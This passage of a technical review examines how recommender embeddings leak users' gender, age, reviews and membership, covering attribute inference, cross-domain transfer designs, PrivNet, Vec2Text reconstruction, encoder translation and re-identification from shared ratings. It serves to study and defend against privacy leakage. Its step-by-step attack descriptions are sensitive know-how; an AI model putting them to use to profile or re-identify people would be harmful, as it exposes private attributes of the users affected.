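RAPI also predicted which of 21 occupations a MovieLens user had, with an accuracy of up to 21.4%. Students, the largest group, make up about 12.6% of users. Zhang and Liu report an accuracy of up to 23.9% for seven age groups of readers on the Book-Crossing site and 67.6% for gender on Cold-Rec, which covers news, videos and advertisements. They don't say how common the largest class is in either dataset, so we can't tell from these figures how much the lists leak.

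Recommendations reveal more about an attribute if the recommender uses it as input. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker both the films each person had rated and the films recommended to them, for the 943 users of a smaller MovieLens dataset. When the recommender learned only from ratings, the attack's F1 for gender was between 0.77 and 0.81, depending on the length of the recommendation list. When a graph-based recommender also took each user's gender, age and occupation as input, the F1 rose to between 0.84 and 0.89. The attacker had the rated films in both cases, so the difference comes from the recommendations. But the attacker might have achieved most of its success against the first recommender from the rated films alone.

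### Is it only imputation?

Statisticians routinely fill gaps in survey data by predicting a person's missing answers from their other answers. This is called imputation, and statisticians have not traditionally regarded it as a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans argue that most published attribute inference attacks are also imputation and gain almost nothing from the model they target.

One experiment gave attackers identical background data and varied only their access to a model. The model was a neural network trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. Each attacker knew all the fields except ethnicity in 10,000 patients' records and had to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The table shows the share of correct picks for attackers with different numbers of labelled records.

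| Access to the model | 5,000 labelled records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imputation) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Can query it | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Can read its internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When an attacker has 5,000 labelled records, access to the model doesn't improve accuracy by more than the margin of error. With only 50 records, an attacker who can read the network's internal values is right twice as often as one who has no model. That attacker finds the ten neurons whose activity is most closely related to the attribute, much as a classifier finds the informative numbers in an embedding. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the model mostly reveals statistics about the population, which are useful only to an attacker who doesn't already have them. They still count this as a privacy risk, because the attacker uses the statistics to learn something about individuals.

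*On the (in)feasibility of attribute inference attacks on machine learning models*, by Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, is also sceptical. Jayaraman and Evans summarise it as finding that attribute inference fails whenever the attacker can't tell who was in the training data. This finding depends on how attacks are scored, because the theoretical work in this line counts only how much more accurate an attack is on people in the training data than on people outside it. A partner that inferred gender equally well for both groups would score zero, however accurate it was.

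The objection is weaker against shared embeddings than against the attacks Jayaraman and Evans examined. In those attacks, the attacker already has most of the target's record, and the model can add only general patterns. A bookshop that receives a film service's embeddings does not have its customers' film ratings. It learns a general pattern from its labelled users, but it applies that pattern to information about each person that only the embedding provided. The objection applies in full when the attacker already has the person's ratings, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

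It is still unclear how much more a partner can infer from the embeddings than from its own records. The bookshop may be able to guess a customer's gender from a first name or past purchases. To measure the gain, an experimenter would train one classifier on the partner's own data and another on that data plus the embeddings, then test both on the same people. If the first were right for 85% of customers and the second for 86%, sharing the embeddings would have revealed little about gender that the partner could not already infer. The experiment should also vary the number of labelled users and draw some of them from a different population, as Jayaraman and Evans did. Resheff, Feng, and Zhang and Liu do not make this comparison. Their results can be measured against a majority baseline, but that baseline represents an attacker who knows nothing else about anyone, and few real partners are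 in that position.

Jayaraman and Evans also object to average accuracy as a measure of harm, because an attacker looking for people with a particular attribute can ignore the doubtful cases. Under the bell-curve assumption above, a cut-off strict enough to flag only 1% of the men on MovieLens would flag about 16% of the women, and 87% of the people it flagged would be women. An attack that is only moderately accurate overall can therefore be quite reliable about some individuals.

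### Which attributes have been tested

Most of the evidence concerns gender and age. Resheff and colleagues tested both on one dataset, and Feng and colleagues tested both on three. Feng and colleagues also attacked the attributes in KuaiSAR, but these are anonymised codes, so a reader can't tell what the attack predicted. Zhang and colleagues, and Zhang and Liu, add occupation. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) uses gender, birth year and occupation. It represents users, films and attributes as a network of linked facts, and infers the attributes from recommended films. Researchers choose these attributes because public datasets include them, but these are also among the facts a partner is most likely to know already.

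These papers' introductions often mention political views and sexual orientation, but none of the experiments predicts either from a recommender's user embeddings, and none tests health. The closest result on politics is from Bhagat and colleagues, who predicted party from ratings of television shows rather than embeddings.

For sexuality and race, Zhang and colleagues cite Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who in 2013 predicted both from the pages people had liked on Facebook. Their method resembles an attack on embeddings because they compressed the table of users and likes with singular value decomposition, a relative of matrix factorization, and trained classifiers on each person's resulting list of numbers. Facebook likes cover politics, religion and nightlife as well as entertainment, so the result doesn't carry over directly to film ratings. It may apply better to advertising embeddings,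 which draw on similarly broad behaviour.

Rare attributes would be harder to infer reliably. Suppose a health condition affects 2% of users and leaks as strongly as gender does on MovieLens, so the attack correctly classifies 75% of users with the condition and 75% of those without it. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly flag 150 people and wrongly flag 2,450, so only about 6% of those flagged would have the condition. A stricter cut-off would raise that share. The attacker would also have fewer examples of people with the condition to learn from, since 1,000 labelled users would include only about 20. An advertiser might still find such a list useful, and the people on it would have no way of knowing why they were chosen.

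## What a partner company learns from transferred embeddings

The film service's user embeddings help the bookshop most with new customers, who haven't bought anything yet. Using one company's data to improve another's recommendations is called cross-domain recommendation. *FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of supermarkets and online shopping guides, independent businesses that want to use each other's knowledge. Privacy law and commercial secrecy prevent them from exchanging user IDs and purchase records.

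Learning from the source's data can substantially improve the target's recommendations. In *PrivNet*, Hu and Yang (2020) tested several recommenders on check-ins from Foursquare, an app for recording visits to places. Each recommender ranked the place a user visited next among 99 random ones. A neural recommender that learned only from the target's data put the right place in its top ten for 47.0% of users, compared with 53.4% for a similar one that also learned from the source's data. On MovieLens, the second recommender did no better than the first, although another transfer method raised the share of users with the right film in the top ten from 77.4% to 82.7%.

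### What each design hands over

| What the film service hands over | Must the companies match customers? | What the bookshop can try to infer |
|---|---|---|
| User embeddings | Yes | Gender, age and other attributes; taste in films |
| User embeddings mapped into the bookshop's format | Yes | The same, unless the mapping discards information |
| Item embeddings only | No, only items | Which films share an audience; for obscure films, the tastes of individual raters |
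| Prediction errors for shared customers | Yes | The ratings themselves |

*One for All, All for One* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the first design. Its data covers over a million users across five services: app installation, app use, articles, short videos and long videos. Each service trains its own matrix factorization and shares only the user embeddings. A neural network then compresses each person's five embeddings into one, which every service can use. The raw data stays with each service, but a recipient with attribute labels for some users could train a classifier on all five embeddings at once. The apps people install may also reveal attributes that their taste in films does not.

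The second design converts embeddings from one company's format to the other's. Li and colleagues describe an early example, EMCDR, which learns a mapping from source embeddings to target embeddings and uses it to make recommendations to people new to the target. Whoever learns the mapping must hold both the source and target embeddings of the shared customers.

A reversible mapping doesn't hide any of the information in an embedding. Suppose the mapping turns (p₁, p₂) into (p₁ + p₂, p₁ − p₂), so that Joan's (2, 0.5) becomes (2.5, 1.5). The earlier gender classifier gave her an 82% probability of being a woman. A classifier trained on the mapped embeddings can use weights (0.2, 1.0) with the same constant, −0.5. For Joan, 0.2 × 2.5 + 1.0 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, as before, so the probability is still 82%.

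*Cross-domain Recommendation Without Sharing User-relevant Data* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes sharing only item embeddings. The source company trains a recommender and sends the embeddings of items that both companies offer. The target company then gives each of its users a second embedding, a weighted average of the transferred embeddings of the items that user has chosen. The catalogues have to overlap, so the method suits two film services better than a film service and a bookshop.

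With MovieLens as the source and Netflix as the target, this design ranked the withheld film in the top ten of 100 for 57.8% of users, compared with 51.8% for the same model without the transfer and 54.8% for a method with full access to both companies' data. The transfer helped less between two Chinese video sites, where it raised the hit rate from 58.6% to 60.4%, while the method with full access reached 66.0%.

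Gao and colleagues call the shared data "user-irrelevant" and argue that the privacy risk is minimal because the numbers have no explicit meaning. Their experiments measure recommendation quality, not leakage. The argument is weak, since the source company computes item embeddings from its users' behaviour. Suppose Joan is the only person who has rated an obscure film. Minimising the matrix factorization total from the first section gives that film the embedding

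q = r p / (|p|² + λ)

where p is Joan's embedding and r is her rating. The film's embedding is therefore her own, multiplied by a constant. If p is (2, 0.5), r is 4 and λ is 0.25, then q is about (1.78, 0.44). A partner who knows from a public review that Joan rated the film could multiply this embedding by those of the other films and rank them by how much she would probably like them. With thousands of raters, no single person has much influence. Recommenders that also train on randomly chosen unrated items, as Gao and colleagues' does, would blur the relationship too.

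Guo and colleagues also share only item embeddings, but they acknowledge that these may contain traces of user behaviour. To test this, they simulate an attacker who intercepts the embeddings on the way to a server and tries to infer user behaviour from similarities between them. They report that the system largely protects user information. This result is encouraging, but it may not apply to embeddings learned from ratings alone, because theirs are built partly from product descriptions.

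The fourth design can reveal more than user embeddings do. *Decentralized Multi-Target Cross-Domain Recommendation for Multi-Organization Collaborations* (Diao, Tarokh and Ding, 2021) proposes a way for companies to improve each other's predictions without exchanging data or models. Each company sends its partners the errors in its current predictions for the customers they share, and the partners train their own models to predict those errors. In the first round, the prediction for each item is its average rating, so with the usual squared-error loss, the company sends each user's rating minus the item's average, up to a constant factor.

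In the invented film service, the thriller's ratings are 4, 2 and 4, so the average is 3.33 and Joan's error is 0.67. If the service displays average ratings, as many do, the bookshop can add her error to the average and recover her rating of 4. The message has no entry for the comedy, so the bookshop also learns that she hasn't rated it. This basic version exposes the data it is supposed to protect unless the companies add noise or encryption.

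### How PrivNet works

PrivNet is designed to keep the transferred embeddings useful for recommendation while preventing their use to infer users' attributes. It trains two neural recommenders together on the same users, one for the source company and one for the target.

The source network computes a user's embedding by averaging the embeddings of up to ten items from the user's history, giving more weight to those that resemble the item under consideration. Further layers combine this embedding with that item's embedding to predict the probability that the user will choose the item. The target network does the same with its own items.

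A transfer unit connects the two:

x_trans = H x_S

Here x_S holds the source network's internal values for a user, and H is a learned matrix that converts them to the target's format. The target network adds x_trans to its own internal values before calculating its next layer. In the experiments, this happens at one layer.

A third network plays the attacker. It receives x_trans and predicts the user's gender or age, learning from users who have disclosed them. Its loss, L_attack, is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the correct answer). The two recommenders have a joint loss, L_rec, which is low when they predict users' choices well. PrivNet trains them to minimise

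L_rec − λ L_attack

This λ sets how much recommendation quality is traded for privacy, and is separate from the λ in matrix factorization. If the attacker gives Joan's true gender a probability of 82%, its loss for her is 0.20. If PrivNet reduces that probability to 50%, the loss rises to 0.69. The change is worth making for Joan if it increases the recommendation loss by less than 0.49 when λ = 1, or by less than 0.049 when λ = 0.1.

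Each training round first trains the attacker on the current transferred values, then updates the recommenders and H to reduce the combined loss. The company therefore needs to know the gender or age of some users to hide it for the rest. Hu and Yang hope to relax this requirement in future work.

### What the defence achieved

Hu and Yang tested PrivNet on 5,967 MovieLens users and 29,515 Foursquare users. They split each dataset to create the two "companies". On MovieLens, older films were the source and newer films were the target. On Foursquare, earlier check-ins were the source and later ones were the target. The two halves are more alike than a film service and a bookshop would be. The attacker learned from most of the users and was tested on a separate 20%.

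They report precision, recall and F1, averaging each over the classes in proportion to class size. Recall averaged in this way equals accuracy. If the attack correctly classifies k of the n people in a class, recall for that class is k/n, and its weight is n/N, where N is the total number of people. The product is k/N, and adding this up over the classes gives the share of all users whom the attack classifies correctly. The recall figures should therefore be compared with the majority baseline:

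| Attribute | Majority baseline | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with PrivNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, MovieLens | 72% | 75.6% | 72.5% |
| Age in three groups, MovieLens | 57% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| Gender, Foursquare | about 74% | 75.4% | 71.1% |

The defence succeeds most clearly in protecting age, where it removes nearly all of the attacker's advantage in accuracy. The attacker's F1 falls from 61.4 to 46.3, compared with about 41 for always guessing "under 35".

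For gender on MovieLens, the attack without any defence scores less than four points above the baseline, so there was little leakage to remove. Resheff and colleagues reached 77.8% with embeddings trained on users' ratings across the whole catalogue. One likely reason for the difference is that PrivNet's user embeddings summarise at most ten films.

On Foursquare, the defence barely changes the gender F1, which goes from 68.5 to 68.1. Hu and Yang don't give the share of men and women, but with two classes, the three averages they report are enough to estimate it. These averages fit a majority share of about 74% and a balanced accuracy of about 55%, both with and without the defence. With the defence, the attacker guesses the less common gender more often but is right less often when it does, so its accuracy falls but it is no worse at telling men from women. The same calculation for MovieLens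 shows balanced accuracy falling from about 63% to about 52%, so the defence worked there.

Despite these results, the MovieLens transfers may still contain information about gender. The reported figures suggest that, with the defence in place, the attacker's classifier labels only one or two users in a hundred as women. A partner looking for women could use a lower cut-off, and it would train its own classifier on the finished transfers. Hu and Yang don't report AUC or describe testing a new attacker trained after the defence was complete.

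A larger λ did not always give more protection. The F1 for gender fell until λ reached 0.1 on Foursquare and 0.25 on MovieLens, then rose again. Only the F1 for age kept falling. On MovieLens, recommendation quality also declined as λ rose from 0 to 0.1.

Hu and Yang also tried adding noise to the ratings instead of using a simulated attacker. Gender inference on MovieLens was still 75.4% accurate, almost the same as with no defence. As in Strucks's experiment, the choice of films was enough to reveal gender, since 50 films had ratings only from women and 350 had ratings only from men.

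### Few designs face an attack

Most papers on privacy-preserving transfer between companies call it private because each company keeps its raw data, but they don't test that claim by attacking the data the companies exchange. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2025) also say, in *Camouflaged Variational Graph AutoEncoder Against Attribute Inference Attacks for Cross-Domain Recommendation*, that research in this area often ignores leakage. They attacked the transferred information with several models and found a much larger leak than Hu and Yang did. On average, the models correctly inferred gender for 83.2% of users and age for 39.0%. The best model reached 88.5% for gender and 46.3% for age.

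The best reported results are 25.1% above "random inference" for gender and 64.0% above it for age, which implies baselines of about 71% and 28%. If 71% is the share of the majority gender, the best attack made about 60% fewer errors than always guessing that gender. For PrivNet's undefended MovieLens transfers, the reduction was about 14%. Logistic regression on complete MovieLens histories reached only about 80% accuracy, so the larger reduction probably reflects different data or a better-informed attacker. Still, it suggests that PrivNet's experiments are a poor guide to how much a transfer can leak.

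In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Cross-Domain Recommender Systems*, Yang and Liu (2025) infer membership instead. According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), their attacker sees the target company's recommendations and part of a person's behaviour, and predicts whether that person's data was used to train the source's recommender, the target's, or both. Someone who sees the bookshop's recommendations might learn who uses the film service. The survey cautions that success may depend on how many customers the companies share, how closely they align their embeddings and how much behaviour the attacker already knows.

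### Matching reveals customers

A curious partner often doesn't need a membership attack, because the companies must match their customers before transferring anything about them. Diao and colleagues' procedure begins by listing the users each pair of organisations has in common, and PrivNet assumes both companies have the same users.

Companies can match customers by comparing email addresses or scrambled versions of them. When Joan's address appears on both lists, the bookshop and the film service each learn that she uses the other. This is practically certain, unlike a guess from an embedding. If the film service trains on all its customers' ratings, the bookshop also knows that her data was used in training.

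A match reveals little about someone if it shows that they use a film service, but a lot if it shows that they use a dating site for gay men, a fertility clinic's app or a debt-advice service. In such cases the match could be more harmful than anything a classifier infers from the embedding. If the bookshop knows that the film service submitted its full customer list, it can also conclude that its unmatched customers probably don't use the film service.

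Even with private set intersection, the companies learn which customers they share, and they learn more as the number of partners grows. If five companies match customers with one another, each learns, for every one of its customers, which of the other four companies that customer also uses.

Companies that share only item embeddings can avoid comparing customer lists. Gao and colleagues, for example, match films by title. Removing names from user embeddings is a less reliable way to protect customers' identities. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites research that uses rating patterns to link people's identities across datasets from different domains. A partner with its own records of the same people might be able to use embeddings in a similar way to identify customers whom the source company never agreed to identify.

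## Reading reviews and item descriptions out of language embeddings

Many recommenders now learn from text as well as behaviour. A pretrained language model, called an encoder, turns a plot summary or a review into a few hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. These language embeddings help most with new items, which have a description before anyone has rated them.

The user embeddings that one company sends another can also contain information from text the users wrote. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework with Multi-Modal Data for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Wang, Sang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for two services with the same users and tests it on Amazon data. The system collects each person's reviews, embeds them with Sentence-Transformer, a freely available encoder, and combines the result with an embedding learned from the person's ratings. The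 services add random noise to the user embeddings before exchanging them.

The embeddings in the earlier sections came from training runs that only the company could repeat. A public encoder gives the same text the same numbers on anyone's computer, so an attacker can embed a guess and check how close it comes. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a film service shares the embedding (3, 4) without naming the film. An attacker embeds two plot summaries and gets (8, 6) and (5, 0). Their similarities to the shared embedding are 48/50 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.60, so the first film is the better guess.

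A public encoder also makes labelled users easier to find. A partner can embed any public reviews whose authors state their gender and train a classifier on those embeddings, whereas attacking matrix factorization embeddings requires knowing the gender of some people in the transfer.

### What reviews reveal about their authors

Most of the evidence comes from Trustpilot, a site where people review companies and can state their gender and year of birth. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, trained a small neural network to predict the star rating from the text of a review. They then trained an attacker to predict the author's gender and age group (under 35 or over 45) from the network's internal embedding of the review. These are the attacker's accuracies, next to the majority baselines:

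| Reviews from | Gender, baseline | Gender, attack | Age, baseline | Age, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| France | 61.0% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 60.6% |
| Germany | 75.2% | 75.2% | 50.9% | 58.6% |
| United Kingdom | 58.8% | 59.9% | 56.7% | 61.8% |
| United States | 63.5% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.9% |

Age leaks in four of the five countries, but gender hardly leaks at all. The reviews do contain information about gender, because a network trained directly to predict it beat the baseline by 8 to 11 points in every country except Germany. A small network trained only to predict star ratings seems to discard most of that information.

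Pretrained encoders keep more personal information. In *You Are What You Write*, Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022) predicted reviewers' gender and which of three age groups they belonged to from Trustpilot reviews embedded with BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. The table shows the F1 score for the encoder that leaked the most. The baselines are scores that were identical to three decimal places for several heavily defended encoders, which would happen if the attacker gave the same answer for everyone.

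| Language | Gender, baseline | Gender, attack | Age, baseline | Age, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| German | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Danish | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Norwegian | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The English figures look doubtful. With RoBERTa, the attack scored 0.77 for gender, age and country, although these are very different problems. When Plant and colleagues replaced some words with similar ones as a mild defence, the score for age fell to 0.50 but the score for country rose to 0.81, even though replacing words should not make the writer's country easier to predict.

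The results for the other four languages are more reliable, and they show a clear leak of gender and a smaller one of age. In French, grammar probably explains part of the gender leak, since a satisfied woman writes "satisfaite" and a satisfied man writes "satisfait". Age may look easier to infer in the 2018 experiment than it really is, because Coavoux and colleagues left out everyone between 35 and 45.

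Models can also infer personal attributes from text other than reviews. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that even lightweight models could predict the gender and age of Reddit commenters from their comments, though success varied between communities and personality was harder to predict.

The Trustpilot experiments classify one review at a time. A system like that of Wang and colleagues pools all of a person's reviews, which should give an attacker more evidence, but it also mixes the reviews with ratings and adds noise. The Trustpilot results don't show how much information about gender or age would leak from such a mixture.

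### Reconstructing the text

An attacker may also try to recover the words. The best-known method is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. One model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, generates a first guess. The attacker embeds the guess with the target's encoder and measures its distance from the target embedding. A second model takes the guess, both embeddings and their difference, and generates a corrected text. The attacker repeats the embedding and correction steps up to 50 times, keeping several of the closest candidates each time.

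Morris and colleagues tested the procedure on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The first guess was never exactly right, but the full procedure recovered 92% of the passages word for word. With an encoder from OpenAI, it exactly recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens and 8% of those of about 81 tokens, though even the longer reconstructions contained most of the right words. It also recovered the full patient name 89% of the time from hospital notes with invented names.

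Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main result, recovering 94% of passages exactly. They found that the attack depends heavily on text length and does worse on unfamiliar material, in several cases much worse than the original paper reported. The attack still recovered 36% of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones, although passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture.

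They also tested a defence that takes little compute, rounding each number in the embedding to eight bits. BLEU scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. On one collection, rounding cut BLEU from 59 to 19 and left search quality unchanged. On a collection of short questions, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27.

The attack also works on newer commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for each of three encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. These are the shares it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters:

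| Encoder | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open, 2021) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Health questions may be easier to recover because many follow a formula such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who ran more rounds could probably recover more. Training the attack on the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a company or a university group could easily afford.

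*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN trains a text generator on the attacker's own encoder and learns a linear map from the target's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text uses a general language model to propose sentences. It needs no leaked pairs of text and embedding, but it must be able to query the target's encoder. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a network to remove noise from embeddings before reconstructing the text, so noise that stops plain Vec2Text may not stop an attacker who expects it.

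None of these experiments reconstructs product reviews from a recommender. Only short reviews resemble the texts that Vec2Text handles well. The threat is greatest for private text, such as search queries or customer service messages, if the company embeds each text separately. Published reviews are already readable, but an attacker could embed all the public reviews on a site and look for one that matches a shared embedding, which would link that embedding to the reviewer's profile. If an embedding averages fifty reviews, there is no single text to recover.

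### Matching embeddings to known films and books

Item descriptions are usually public, so an attacker can search a catalogue for the film or book that fits each embedding instead of reconstructing the description. Beková and Alves tested this in *Encoded but Exposed* on the 10,000 most popular films in MovieLens 32M and the 10,000 most popular books in GoodReads. They used six popular Sentence-Transformer models, three that produce 384 numbers per text and three that produce 768.

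The simulated company embeds either each item's title and description or the description alone. The attacker has the same encoder but not the same text, so it embeds either titles or descriptions that the language model gpt-oss-20b wrote for the experiment. For each of the company's embeddings, the attacker then ranks every candidate in its catalogue by cosine similarity.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right candidate. If the attack ranks the right candidate first for one film, second for another and tenth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. The share of items whose right candidate ranks first is between 2 × MRR − 1 and the MRR, so an MRR of 0.86 means that the attack ranks the right candidate first for between 72% and 86% of items. Ranking 5,000 candidates at random would give an MRR of about 0.002.

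The table gives the lowest and highest MRR across the six encoders for catalogues of 5,000 items. The obfuscated descriptions keep the general plot but leave out titles, actors, directors and other identifying names.

| What the company embeds | What the attacker embeds | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Title | 0.91–0.99 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Title and description | Its own description | 0.65–0.73 | 0.49–0.86 |
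| Description | Title | 0.69–0.88 | 0.34–0.59 |
| Description | Its own description | 0.61–0.73 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Obfuscated description | Title | 0.06–0.09 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Obfuscated description | Its own description | 0.32–0.37 | 0.32–0.39 |

An attacker can still identify a film when its title is left out of the embedded text. Film titles alone match plot summaries well, perhaps because summaries often repeat the title or name characters mentioned in it. For books, the attacker relies more on similarity in meaning. Longer embeddings did not consistently leak more. MiniLM-L6, one of the 384-dimensional encoders, leaked about as much as the worst of the 768-dimensional ones.

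Obfuscation defeats an attacker who has only film titles, but not one who has descriptions. For one multilingual encoder, obfuscating the book descriptions didn't reduce the mean reciprocal rank against the attacker's own descriptions (0.33 before, 0.34 after). The same language model wrote both the attacker's descriptions and the obfuscated ones, so an attacker whose descriptions came from another source might do somewhat worse.

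In the results above, the company and the attacker have the same list of items, which Beková and Alves call a closed candidate set. In the open setting, the attacker's catalogue also contains items that the company doesn't offer. These extra items affected the results only by increasing the number of candidates. With 3,000 candidates, the open and closed results agree to within 0.01, because the attack ranks the candidates for each embedding separately. An attacker who knew the lists were identical could do better by ruling out titles it had already assigned. The experiment doesn't cover items missing from the attacker's catalogue, and it uses only popular items, whose public descriptions are easy to find.

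### From identified items to identified users

Identifying the film behind an embedding does little harm unless the shared data also show which users rated it. Suppose a film service shares its rating table with names removed and titles replaced by language embeddings. An attacker who recovers the titles from the embeddings and already knows a few of Joan's ratings can look for her row and read the rest of her history.

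For each user in the table, the attacker takes each of Joan's known ratings and finds the most similar item to which that user gave the same number of stars. The user's score is the sum of these similarities. Suppose the attacker knows that Joan gave the thriller 4 stars and the romance 1. The attacker embeds their own descriptions of the two films, and each description has a similarity of 0.8 to the right item and 0.3 to the others. Joan's row scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Marta's scores 0.8 because she gave the thriller 4 stars but gave nothing 1 star. Idris's scores 0.3 because he gave the romance 4 stars and gave nothing 1 star.

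On MovieLens, the MRR for finding the right user rose rapidly with the number of known ratings. Obfuscating the descriptions reduced it substantially only when the attacker had titles alone. The attack can work without identifying any film correctly, because it only needs the right user's films to be a closer match overall than anyone else's. As with re-identification from raw ratings, it relies on the fact that few people share the same combination of films and scores.

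The attack assumes that the attacker knows the exact number of stars. The scoring rule also favours people who have rated many films, since a long history is more likely to contain something similar by chance.

Obfuscation also makes the recommendations worse. Beková and Alves trained a form of matrix factorization that took item embeddings from the text and learned only the user embeddings from ratings. With obfuscated text, the predicted ratings had larger errors and matched users' rankings of the films less closely. This is unsurprising because many people choose films by their actors, director or franchise, which obfuscation removes.

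These results concern text about items, written by studios, publishers or a language model. The text reveals information about a user only through the ratings attached to the items. The Trustpilot experiments, by contrast, show that a person's own writing can reveal facts about them even without ratings.

### Keeping the encoder secret

All these attacks are easier if the attacker knows which encoder the company uses, so a company might try to keep it secret. In advertising it can hardly do so, because Agentic Audiences puts the model's name in the bid request. Elsewhere, an attacker may be able to identify the encoder. Beková and Alves trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each candidate encoder with the right embedding length, then checked which autoencoder reconstructed the company's embeddings with the smallest error. In every case it was the one trained on the right encoder.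 This works only if the company's encoder is among the candidates, but most companies choose from a fairly short list of popular models.

The text may not be safe even when the encoder is unknown. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, without using any text embedded by both. Their method, vec2vec, relies on different encoders arranging texts by meaning in roughly the same way. If crime dramas lie close to thrillers and far from cookery books in one encoder's space, they probably do in the other's.

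The attacker embeds a large collection of its own texts with the known encoder and trains a network to convert between the two sets of embeddings. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the first is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating an embedding into the other format and back must also return the original, and the translation must preserve similarities between texts.

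Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million embeddings from each encoder, computed from different passages of the same collection. Out of 8,192 real embeddings, the one closest to the translated embedding belonged to the same text for 82–100% of texts, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records, which are unlike the training text, the figure was 1–60% for encoders built on different base models. For the most favourable pair, a reconstruction attack on the translated embeddings revealed something about the content of 80% of 50 company emails, as judged by GPT-4o.

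The attack's success depends heavily on the number of embeddings available. For one pair of encoders, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder gave 81% correct matches, while 10,000 gave 1%. A film service with 10,000 titles would probably be safe from this version of the attack, but a large shop or a site with millions of reviews would not. Simpler methods may need less data. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the competing networks with a single linear conversion, which it finds by matching landmarks in the two spaces.

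Translation is easier still when the attacker knows the text behind some of the embeddings. *Vec2Vec* (Gao, 2023), an unrelated method with almost the same name, trained a small network on reviews embedded by two encoders to convert one encoder's embeddings to the other's. *SHARD* (2026) applies the idea to embeddings hidden by a secret rotation, which changes every number but preserves all the cosine similarities. The attacker can use known examples to undo the rotation, then look up each remaining embedding in a public collection that contains the same texts. Film catalogues are especially exposed because an attacker can guess that the most frequently rated items are the most famous films, and can find descriptions of the rest online.

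## Testing whether a person was in the training data

Whether someone is a customer can itself be private. If a clinic trains a recommender of treatment plans on its patients' records, anyone who learns that Joan's record was in the training data also learns that she was a patient. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, note that people could also use user-level membership inference to check whether a company trained on their data, for example after they had opted out.

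### What is left to infer

A partner that receives a row labelled with Joan's name already knows she is a customer. An attacker has to infer membership when they see only a recommender's output, or hold an embedding without knowing whose behaviour it describes.

Even a recommendation list can partly reveal whether a person was in the training data. Someone who can open Joan's page on the film service already knows that she has an account, so the only open question is whether the service trained on her ratings. Other attackers might be able to submit any history to a recommender and read the result, as a shop that rents its recommender from another company might. They can then submit Joan's history and try to work out whether the recommender was trained on it.

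### Comparing a history with recommendations

Zhang and colleagues published the first membership inference attack on recommenders. It relies on the idea that personalised recommendations resemble what the person has already chosen. The attacker can see each person's history and recommendation list, but not the scores or the recommender's internals.

The attacker first needs item embeddings. The target's own are hidden, so the attacker collects ratings of the same items from elsewhere and runs its own matrix factorization. It then averages the embeddings of the items in a person's history (h) and of the items recommended to them (t), and subtracts:

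z = h − t

Suppose the films in Priya's history average (1.9, 0.2) and her recommendations average (1.6, 0.2). Then z is (0.3, 0). If the service knew nothing about her and showed her the most popular films, which average (1, 1), z would be (0.9, −0.8), a much larger gap.

To learn which gaps indicate membership, the attacker trains a shadow model on some of the users in its own dataset and leaves out the rest. The attacker then calculates z for both groups and trains a small neural network to tell them apart. It can then apply this network to people whose membership it doesn't know.

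Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon Digital Music, Last.fm and MovieLens 1M, using 100 recommendations per person. The recommenders were matrix factorization, a neural model and item-based filtering, which recommends items similar to those the person has chosen. These are the AUCs on Amazon Digital Music when the shadow model learns from similar data:

| Shadow model | Target: item-based | Target: matrix factorization | Target: neural |
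|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.750 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.843 | 0.775 | 0.554 |
| Neural | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.987 |

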